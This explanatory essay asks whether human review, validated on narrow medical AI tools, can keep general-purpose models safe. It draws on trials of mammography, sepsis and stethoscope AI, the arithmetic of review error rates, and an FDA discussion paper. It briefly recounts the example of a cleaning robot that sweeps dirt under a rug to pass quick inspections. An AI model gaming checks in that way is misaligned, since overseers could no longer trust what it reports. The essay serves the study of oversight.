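# Why oversight methods validated on narrow tools may fail for general-purpose models

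## What does human review of an AI tool take for granted?

In human review of AI, a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks again at a mammogram that a program has marked as suspicious, or a judge reads a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and then makes the bail decision herself. Engineers and lawyers also call this human oversight, or a "human in the loop". Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe it as the most commonly proposed safety measure for high-stakes uses of AI.

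The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that makers of "high-risk" systems design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. This requirement does not bind anyone yet. On the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

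Most of the experience behind rules requiring human review comes from programs that do one job. Organisations now give the same kinds of work to models that will attempt almost any task, and they keep human review as the safeguard. Whether it still protects people depends on why it worked for the narrower programs, to the extent that it did.

### Terms

A narrow tool is an AI system built and tested for one task, with a fixed kind of input and output. The mammogram reader and the reoffending score are examples. A general-purpose model attempts any task that a user describes in a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Relins and Birks argue that a product should be classified by its underlying model, regardless of how it is packaged, so a report-writing product for police officers counts as general-purpose if a general-purpose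 model writes the reports. An agent is a general-purpose model that takes a series of actions with software tools instead of giving one answer.

The reviewer must accept, correct or reject what the system produces. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says this role usually goes to either experts in the subject, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or oversight specialists, who are trained in how AI systems fail. Both are liable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The AI Act takes the unusual step of naming this bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences.

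Intended use means the purpose, users and setting for which a maker tests a product and a regulator authorises it. The EU AI Act uses the term "intended purpose", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. The same article describes a general-purpose system as one that can serve "a variety of purposes", so it is unclear what a single measurement of performance would measure.

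Validation is evidence, gathered before anyone relies on a tool or an oversight method, that it performs as claimed under stated conditions. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean data for tuning a model during development. That is a different thing.)

People who validate an AI tool can easily forget to test the person who checks its output. Suppose a hospital knows from a good trial that its mammogram program finds 90 of every 100 cancers. The hospital still doesn't know how many of the program's mistakes its radiologists notice. To find out, it needs a second experiment that shows radiologists a mixture of correct and incorrect outputs and counts the ones they change.

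European law is much more exact about testing an AI system than about testing the people who review its output. Makers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Its *Article 26* page says reviewers must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", plus support. Under Article 14, they should also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. None of these three articles sets a share of errors that a reviewer has to catch. This gap is a practical problem for regulators and the subject of *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) states that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

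### The arithmetic of review

Whether review reduces errors depends on three quantities. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

After review, two kinds of error remain. The reviewer missed some of the original ones, a fraction e(1 − d) of all outputs. The reviewer also created new ones by changing outputs that were right, a fraction (1 − e)f. Therefore:

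error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. Review lowers it by ed − (1 − e)f, so review helps only if ed exceeds (1 − e)f.

A system with an error rate of 10% gets 100 of every 1,000 outputs wrong. A reviewer with a detection rate of 70% and a false override rate of 2% catches 70 of these errors and misses 30, but also spoils 18 of the 900 correct outputs. That leaves 48 errors, or 4.8%, so review cuts the error rate by about half. A reviewer with the same false override rate who catches only 20% of errors misses 80 and spoils 18 correct outputs, leaving 98 errors, or 9.8%. This is hardly better than no review, even though the organisation pays a person to check every output.

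Review is less likely to reduce errors as the system gets more accurate. If the error rate falls to 1% and the false override rate stays at 2%, the system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the reviewer introduces about 20. Even a reviewer who catches all 10 therefore doubles the error rate. The condition can also be written as d/f > (1 − e)/e, where the right side is the odds that an output is correct. Those odds are 9 to 1 when the error rate is 10% and 99 to 1 when it is 1%. The first reviewer above, with a ratio of 35 to 1, reduces errors at the 10% rate but adds them at the 1% rate.

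A reviewer can respond to this, up to a point, because the detection rate d and the false override rate f move together. Psychologists model checking as signal detection, in which an observer looks for signs of an error and intervenes when the evidence passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but spoils more good work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people work with AI, applies this model to checking AI output and gives a formula for the best threshold. The threshold rises with the odds that a statement is true and with the harm a false alarm does, and falls as misses become more harmful. On the textbook version of the model, the reviewer with a detection rate of 70% and a false override rate of 2% could cut false overrides to 0.1% by demanding much stronger evidence, but would then detect only about 30% of errors.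 If the system's error rate were 1%, review would reduce it to about 0.8%, a small gain that the reviewer can secure only by knowing roughly how often the system is wrong.

A reviewer's detection rate means little on its own, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion", and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones.

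The formula makes two simplifications. The first is that reviewers correct every error they catch, which is often untrue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, where a person notices the problem, and intervention, where the person needs the opportunity and the means to act on it. If reviewers successfully correct only a share c of what they catch, d becomes dc in the first term. With c at 80%, the 4.8% in the first example rises to 6.2%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments, also separates these steps. The AI flags possible errors and people correct them, each with an assumed success rate of 80%, so only 64% of detectable errors are corrected. When the simulation relied on AI flags alone and human correction fell to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors, compared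 with 21 under perfect correction. These are modelled outcomes, but they show that correcting errors can matter as much as noticing them.

The formula also counts every error as equally bad. A missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary second scan, so an organisation may reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, depending on how much worse the miss would be. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) works through a case in which AI models oversee 1,000 items, half of them flawed. Showing the overseer a detailed record of how the work was done cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. The detailed record is therefore worth using only if a miss is at least about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. Some false alarms only waste a colleague's time, and the formula counts them as errors only when they lead someone to change a correct output.

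### Three assumptions

Anyone arguing that human review makes a system safe needs a reason to believe that the trial numbers in the formula will hold in ordinary use. For narrow tools, that reason rests on three assumptions, which people seldom state because the tools usually seemed to satisfy them.

**The domain is bounded.** The kinds of input, the kinds of output and the standard for a correct answer are all settled in advance, and people use the tool only within those limits. This makes e measurable. Relins and Birks trace this to the way engineers build a narrow tool. They define the task, collect examples labelled with the right answer, and train the system to reduce the difference between its output and the labels. The same process produces the error rate, which analysts can break down by age, sex or ethnicity. Because the task stays the same from place to place, a finding in one hospital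 or police force is some guide to the next, and so are the reviewer's rates. A reviewer's detection rate on mammograms would be of little use for predicting how many errors they would catch in contracts.

**The reviewer is an expert.** The reviewer knows the domain well enough to judge outputs without relying on the tool, and has the time and authority to act on that judgement. This assumption is supposed to keep d high and f low. Relins and Birks describe a division of labour in which the tool supplies a score of known accuracy, and the human adds context the tool lacks, weighs the tool's reported weaknesses and takes responsibility for the decision. The reviewer is not expected to retrace the calculation, so the expertise that counts is knowledge of the case. An organisation can lose the use of that expertise even if it keeps all its experts. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures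 We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that review can become nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

**The failure modes can be listed.** The makers can list beforehand nearly all the ways the tool goes wrong. A reviewer with such a list knows where to look, and an engineer can build a safeguard against each item. Whoever validates the reviewer relies on the list just as much, to choose which errors go into the experiment. A detection rate of 70% on familiar errors doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones reviewers would catch. If half the errors in real use were of a kind that nobody had listed, and reviewers caught only 10% of those, the true detection rate would be 40%, and error after review in the first example would be 7.8% instead of 4.8%, but the trial would not have revealed the difference.

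European law relies only partly on this third assumption. Article 9 requires makers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of a system when it is used for its intended purpose. It also requires them to evaluate other risks that emerge once the system is on the market, which implies that the first list will be incomplete.

### Where the question comes from

Doubts about whether people can reliably supervise machines predate modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the operators of automated chemical plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who distrust human operators automate whatever they can and leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks are harder than the job that was automated. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time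 an emergency comes. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that where human judgement was inadequate to begin with, the monitor "has been given an impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) records the same objection to the oversight of AI, since developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts.

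Bainbridge also had doubts about lists of failures. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The paper also offers remedies, including regular practice at manual control and automatic systems that fail obviously. It draws on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, and parts of it fit some reviewers better than others. The half-hour limit, for example, applies to someone watching a quiet control panel and fits less well for a lawyer correcting a draft contract, who is at least reading it.

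AI researchers encountered a related problem in training. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans offices. Its designers want a result that would satisfy the user after a few hours of detailed inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting every training attempt. They have to rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper called the search for good behaviour under such limited checking "scalable oversight". In this first version, people could recognise a clean office but didn't have time to check often enough. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave the term its harder modern sense of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at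 the task, and tested such supervision with non-experts.

Amodei and colleagues described a robot helicopter with a fixed manoeuvre that takes over whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. Such a safeguard is enough if the possible failures are few and the designers have foreseen every one. For a system that runs a power grid, they thought it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against every possible failure. Asking a human to approve the risky actions would not necessarily solve the problem either, because there might be too many of them, or they might come too fast to judge.

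In 2016 this was mostly a problem about future systems. General-purpose models have made it an everyday problem, largely because they are cheap to apply. A narrow tool needs labelled data, specialist engineers and a problem worth the expense, so there were fewer tools and auditors had some chance of keeping up. With a general-purpose model, as Relins and Birks point out, a new application takes about as much work as writing a prompt. A model that drafts an officer's emails can be used the same afternoon to summarise a witness statement or sort referrals about children at risk. Reviewers who used to consider a score now receive several paragraphs of fluent prose, often with no single correct answer to compare them with. When the system is an agent, they also receive a long record of its actions.

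Organisations have nonetheless kept the human check, and many have little else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems across 26 fields relied primarily on human evaluation. The figure does not measure how often reviewers catch errors.

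## How well did review work on narrow tools?

Narrow tools come closest to meeting the three assumptions, so human review should work best on them. The most informative evidence comes from medicine, where researchers run controlled trials and can usually find out later who was ill. The results are mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. Some compare a tool's output with the truth, without involving a reviewer. Others compare people who have the tool with people who don't, which tests how well the person and tool work together. Only a few measure the detection rate directly, by showing reviewers outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they correct.

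### Tests of the tool

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. In *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026), 357 patients aged 50 or over and at risk of heart disease had two examinations. A primary care provider listened to the heart with an ordinary stethoscope, and a study coordinator separately recorded it with a digital stethoscope for software to analyse. The correct answers came from ultrasound scans of the heart and annotations of audible murmurs. The software had a sensitivity of 92.3%, compared with 46.2% for the providers, but its specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6%.

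This large difference comes from a small number of patients. The software found 12 previously undiagnosed cases of valve disease and the providers found 6, and the percentages match 12 and 6 out of 13. If 13 patients had the disease, one more miss would have lowered the software's sensitivity by nearly eight percentage points. Among the other 344 patients, the software would have raised about 45 false alarms and the providers about 15. The senior author is also director of medical affairs at Eko Health, which makes the device, according to Hardner (2026).

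In a press release from the European Society of Cardiology (2026), the same author said that "use of this device requires doctors to use their own clinical judgement". The study did not test that judgement, because no doctor in it received the software's result and decided whether to believe it. It validated the tool but did not measure how often doctors would catch the tool's errors.

Hospitals sometimes adopt a tool before anyone outside the company that made it has tested it. Epic Systems, a health-records company, released a model in 2018 that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Their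 main measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, well below the figure Epic reported.

At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who had sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. A doctor who reviews the alerts can dismiss the false ones, but she gets no alert for the patients the model missed and would have to find them without its help. The doctors in Michigan often did, since the model picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

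Epic's and Michigan's figures differed partly because the two groups counted different patients as having sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. People therefore disagreed about what counted as a correct answer even for a tool with one job.

Epic has since replaced the model, though more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found that the new version had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its performance still varied between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health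 system needed to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The researchers did not test whether either version saved lives.

Regulators also focus on the tool. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices authorized for sale in the United States. Most makers got authorization by showing that their device was "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance testing to one already on the market. That testing can include doctors using the device, but a maker can meet the standard without showing how many of the device's mistakes those doctors would catch.

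### Tests of the pair

A sensitive tool helps patients only if doctors use it and act on what it finds. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested this in 205 British general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. Some practices, chosen at random, received AI stethoscopes, while the others worked as usual. Doctors carried out nearly 13,000 AI-assisted examinations in a year, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, but the two groups detected heart failure at similar rates. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology itself worked well.

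Mammography has the longest record of this kind. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to consider. *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

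*Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms*, a 2007 release from the US National Institutes of Health, reports that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked. They rejected nearly all the false marks but accepted enough to make their readings less accurate. The researchers estimated that each extra cancer found with the software came with 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies. Radiologists were still using the software on 74% of mammograms by 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

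Fenton and colleagues did not assign facilities to the software at random, so other changes at the seven facilities that adopted it could explain part of the result. The result was better in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised English trial of 31,057 women, where one radiologist with the software found about as many cancers as two without it. But a later study of 323,973 women again found no benefit. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that study's sensitivity as 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, with almost identical specificity.

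Modern mammography AI has done much better in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

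The trial's main result concerns interval cancers, which are missed at screening and found between rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard screening. They ruled out an increase of more than 18%, so AI-supported screening met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization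 on cancer screening*.

This is strong evidence for pairing radiologists with the software, at least in one country and over one screening round. AJMC (2026) adds that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The trial cannot show how much the radiologists' checking contributed, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone and the published results don't give the number of wrong scores that radiologists noticed. Much of the gain may have come from the division of labour, since the software sent the second radiologist to the examinations most likely to contain a cancer. With computer-aided detection, one radiologist had to judge thousands of marks. The gain may also have come from the newer software's far greater accuracy, and the trial cannot separate the two explanations.

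The widest survey of human-AI pairs outside screening is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the evidence is mostly about review.

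Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare unlike tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But the combination did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better in each experiment, the people or the AI. On average, then, an organisation that cared only about measured performance should have used the better of the two alone.

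Combining people with AI did help when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In those experiments, the pair beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone.

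Given the AI's error rate, these scores put limits on how often the participants corrected its errors and overturned its correct answers. To reach 90% on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. To fall to 69% on the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from the reviewers and the material they reviewed.

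The type of task also mattered. People choosing from a fixed set of options scored 0.27 below the better of the two, while people creating something, such as a text or an image, scored 0.19 above it. The gain is based on only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two popular remedies, made no significant difference.

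Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this picture is too gloomy, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included a condition in which participants were shown the right answers. When participants had both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse, by 0.31. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. The objection is still plausible, but many real reviewers also work without prompt feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait two years to learn that she missed a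 cancer.

### Tests of the reviewer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with planted errors. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

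Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of the right ones, as if it made no difference whether the suggestion was right. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, these figures imply that inexperienced reviewers would raise the error rate to about 38% and very experienced ones would lower it to about 29%. A real product would probably make fewer errors, which would leave reviewers with fewer wrong suggestions to correct and more right ones to change by mistake.

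*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) describes an experiment that went further and let the tool fail completely. The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had scripted its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the tool had malfunctioned.

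When the AI was 90% accurate, participants were right 81.5% of the time, so their decisions were less accurate than the AI's recommendations alone. They must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations, however many of its errors they caught. As the AI's accuracy fell, participants were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. In the final block, every recommendation was wrong, so the participants' accuracy of 58.3% was also the share of errors they caught. Guessing at random would have scored 50%.

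Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make reviewers think about the case before the AI can influence them. It did not help. In the final block, participants who answered first ended up with 52.1% correct, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Their initial answers were about as accurate as before, so neither the recordings nor the mismatched pictures explain the drop. They often changed correct answers to agree with an AI that was always wrong.

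Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell over the experiment, even though those answers got no worse, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, though when asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Reviewers can apparently correct many individual errors without realising that the tool has broken, so a hospital that relies on them to report a malfunction may not learn of it for a long time. The researchers think hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect one because they can monitor results across many patients.

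The experiment has limits. Participants heard isolated recordings and could not examine a patient, the tool's reliability always fell in the same order, and few real tools go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. But fatigue and time pressure would probably make real review harder than it was in the experiment. Experience made no measurable difference, so including students does not seem to explain the results.

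In a JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having physicians correct its errors is likely to make care worse. The averages in Vaccaro and colleagues support this argument. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the argument and notes that one co-author runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

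But an average over working tools understates the value of review when a tool breaks. In the heart-sound experiment, participants lowered accuracy by about 8.5 points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58 points when it had failed completely. If those were the only two states, review would reduce total errors whenever the tool was broken for more than about 13% of cases. Below that, the AI alone would make fewer mistakes, but they would come in clusters, with every patient misdiagnosed until somebody noticed. A hospital might reasonably accept more errors overall to avoid such clusters, although better monitoring could provide the same protection with fewer errors.

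A fair baseline for general-purpose models is therefore modest. MASAI shows that people and a narrow tool can work very well together in a carefully designed arrangement, but it doesn't show how many of the tool's errors the people catch. In experiments that did measure this, medically trained reviewers corrected about 20% to 58% of wrong outputs, on tasks in their own field with known right answers.

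## What can testing show when the range of tasks has no boundary?

Every error rate in the studies of narrow tools came from a sample. Researchers tested a few dozen heart recordings or a few hundred thousand mammograms, and readers took the results as a guide to untested cases. Even simple software has to be judged from a sample, because nobody can try every input. Electronic Design's *Testing Maps The Road To Confidence-From-Use* quotes ISO/IEC 29119, an international standard on software testing, which states that "testing is a sampling activity".

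Generalising from a sample is reasonable when the tested cases resemble the later ones. A program that reads mammograms will keep receiving mammograms from similar machines and from women of roughly the same ages. If testers draw cases at random from these mammograms, the program's failure rate on the sample estimates its failure rate on the rest. Testers of a general-purpose model have no such set of cases to sample until people have decided what to use the model for.

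### The rule of three

Suppose a tool passes n independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a tool that rarely fails can easily pass a short series of tests. The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

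After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. This is useful for a narrow tool because it means at most about one failure in every 1,000 cases like those tested.

Suppose a hospital tests a general-purpose model on 40 types of task, such as summarising notes, drafting letters and checking doses. It runs 75 tests of each type, and all 3,000 are clean. The 0.1% bound still holds for the average across the 40 types, but the bound for any single type is 3/75, or 4%. The model could fail on 4% of dose checks and on nothing else, and its average failure rate across the 40 types would still be only 0.1%. To get a bound of 0.1% for every type, the hospital would need 120,000 clean tests, 3,000 of each type. It has no bound for types of task it did not test.

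The same reasoning works for any mixture of tasks. For each type, divide its share of actual use by its share of testing, and call the largest of these ratios w. No type counts for more than w times as much in use as it did in testing, so the overall failure rate can't be more than w times as high either:

failure rate in use < w × 3/n

If dose checks were 2.5% of the tests but make up half of staff requests, w is 20 and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. If staff use the model only for dose checks, w is 40 and the bound is 4%, as before. If staff start using it for a task that the tests left out, calculating w means dividing by zero, so the tests no longer give a bound.

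Narrow tools have this problem too, on a smaller scale. The updated Epic sepsis model, for example, needed different alert settings in different health systems. But those hospitals knew what the model was for, so each could check it on its own patients. With a general-purpose model, w depends on what people type, which a tester can only guess in advance.

These bounds assume that success at one task is no evidence of success at another, which is too pessimistic if the tasks draw on the same skills. A model that summarises 75 cardiology letters without a mistake will probably manage dermatology letters. How much testing a general-purpose model needs therefore depends heavily on how strongly its performance is correlated across tasks.

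The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether human review helps. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs reduces errors only on tasks where the model is wrong more than about 2.8% of the time. If the hospital knows only that the model's error rate is between zero and 4%, it can't tell whether this reviewer removes more errors than they add. The hospital would also need to measure the reviewer separately on each type of task. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a detection rate of 70% to within about nine percentage points. For 40 types of task, it would need 4,000 planted errors and people who know each task well enough to write them.

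### The FDA's discussion paper

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency doubts that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" suit these devices, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA has traditionally relied on extensive tests of a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it wrote that the range for generative devices may be too large for this to be practical.

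The paper is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The FDA says it is not proposing a policy change, and it leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. An alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019, and key guidance followed years later.

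To decide how much evidence a device needs, the FDA suggests rating each of its functions on two axes. The activity axis runs from giving information to directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The consequences axis runs from limited to severe harm if someone relies on a wrong output. The FDA's examples appear in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get such devices authorised. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain calls for a trip to the emergency department is high-risk, even though both only give information. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower-risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

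A function's position on these axes can change. A conversation may begin with general information and become more directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA is also considering whether a function carries more risk when patients use it, because they are less able than clinicians to judge whether an output is reliable.

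The activity axis gives a device credit for having a supervising clinician because, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, oversight decreases as a device becomes more autonomous, and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Whether a device deserves this credit depends on how many errors the clinician catches. In the experiments with mammograms and heart sounds, medically trained reviewers often missed about half of the errors or more.

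For approval, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" assessment modelled on how physicians train and qualify. Makers would start by running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on the finished device instead of the underlying model alone. The FDA lists ten areas the benchmarks might cover, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question.

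Makers would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice. They might run the device on old patient records, or try "shadow deployment", running it in a working clinic without affecting anyone's care. The riskiest devices might need a prospective clinical study. Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA might compare the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

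Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the more basic question of how to write a specification for a device whose outputs vary and whose model may keep changing. The paper does not explain how to do this, although makers normally derive the standard for passing a test from a specification of what the device should do.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. This would improve sampling, because cases from real use arrive in their real proportions. But any failures would harm patients, and somebody would still have to notice them. Innolitics supports the trade, arguing that a premarket study captures one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch. It also says the trade would save money for manufacturers, who are its customers. Lenz points out that the FDA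 has offered to accept postmarket data in this way before but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to do it.

### Can an exam work for a model as it does for a doctor?

Doctors also face an endless variety of cases, and no examiner tests them on every one. Innolitics reports that the FDA applies the same reasoning to devices that accept open-ended inputs.

An exam with a few hundred questions is good evidence of a doctor's ability partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists have known about for more than a century. Examiners can therefore leave out many tasks, such as counting the tablets in a photograph, which anyone who can work out a child's dose can surely do.

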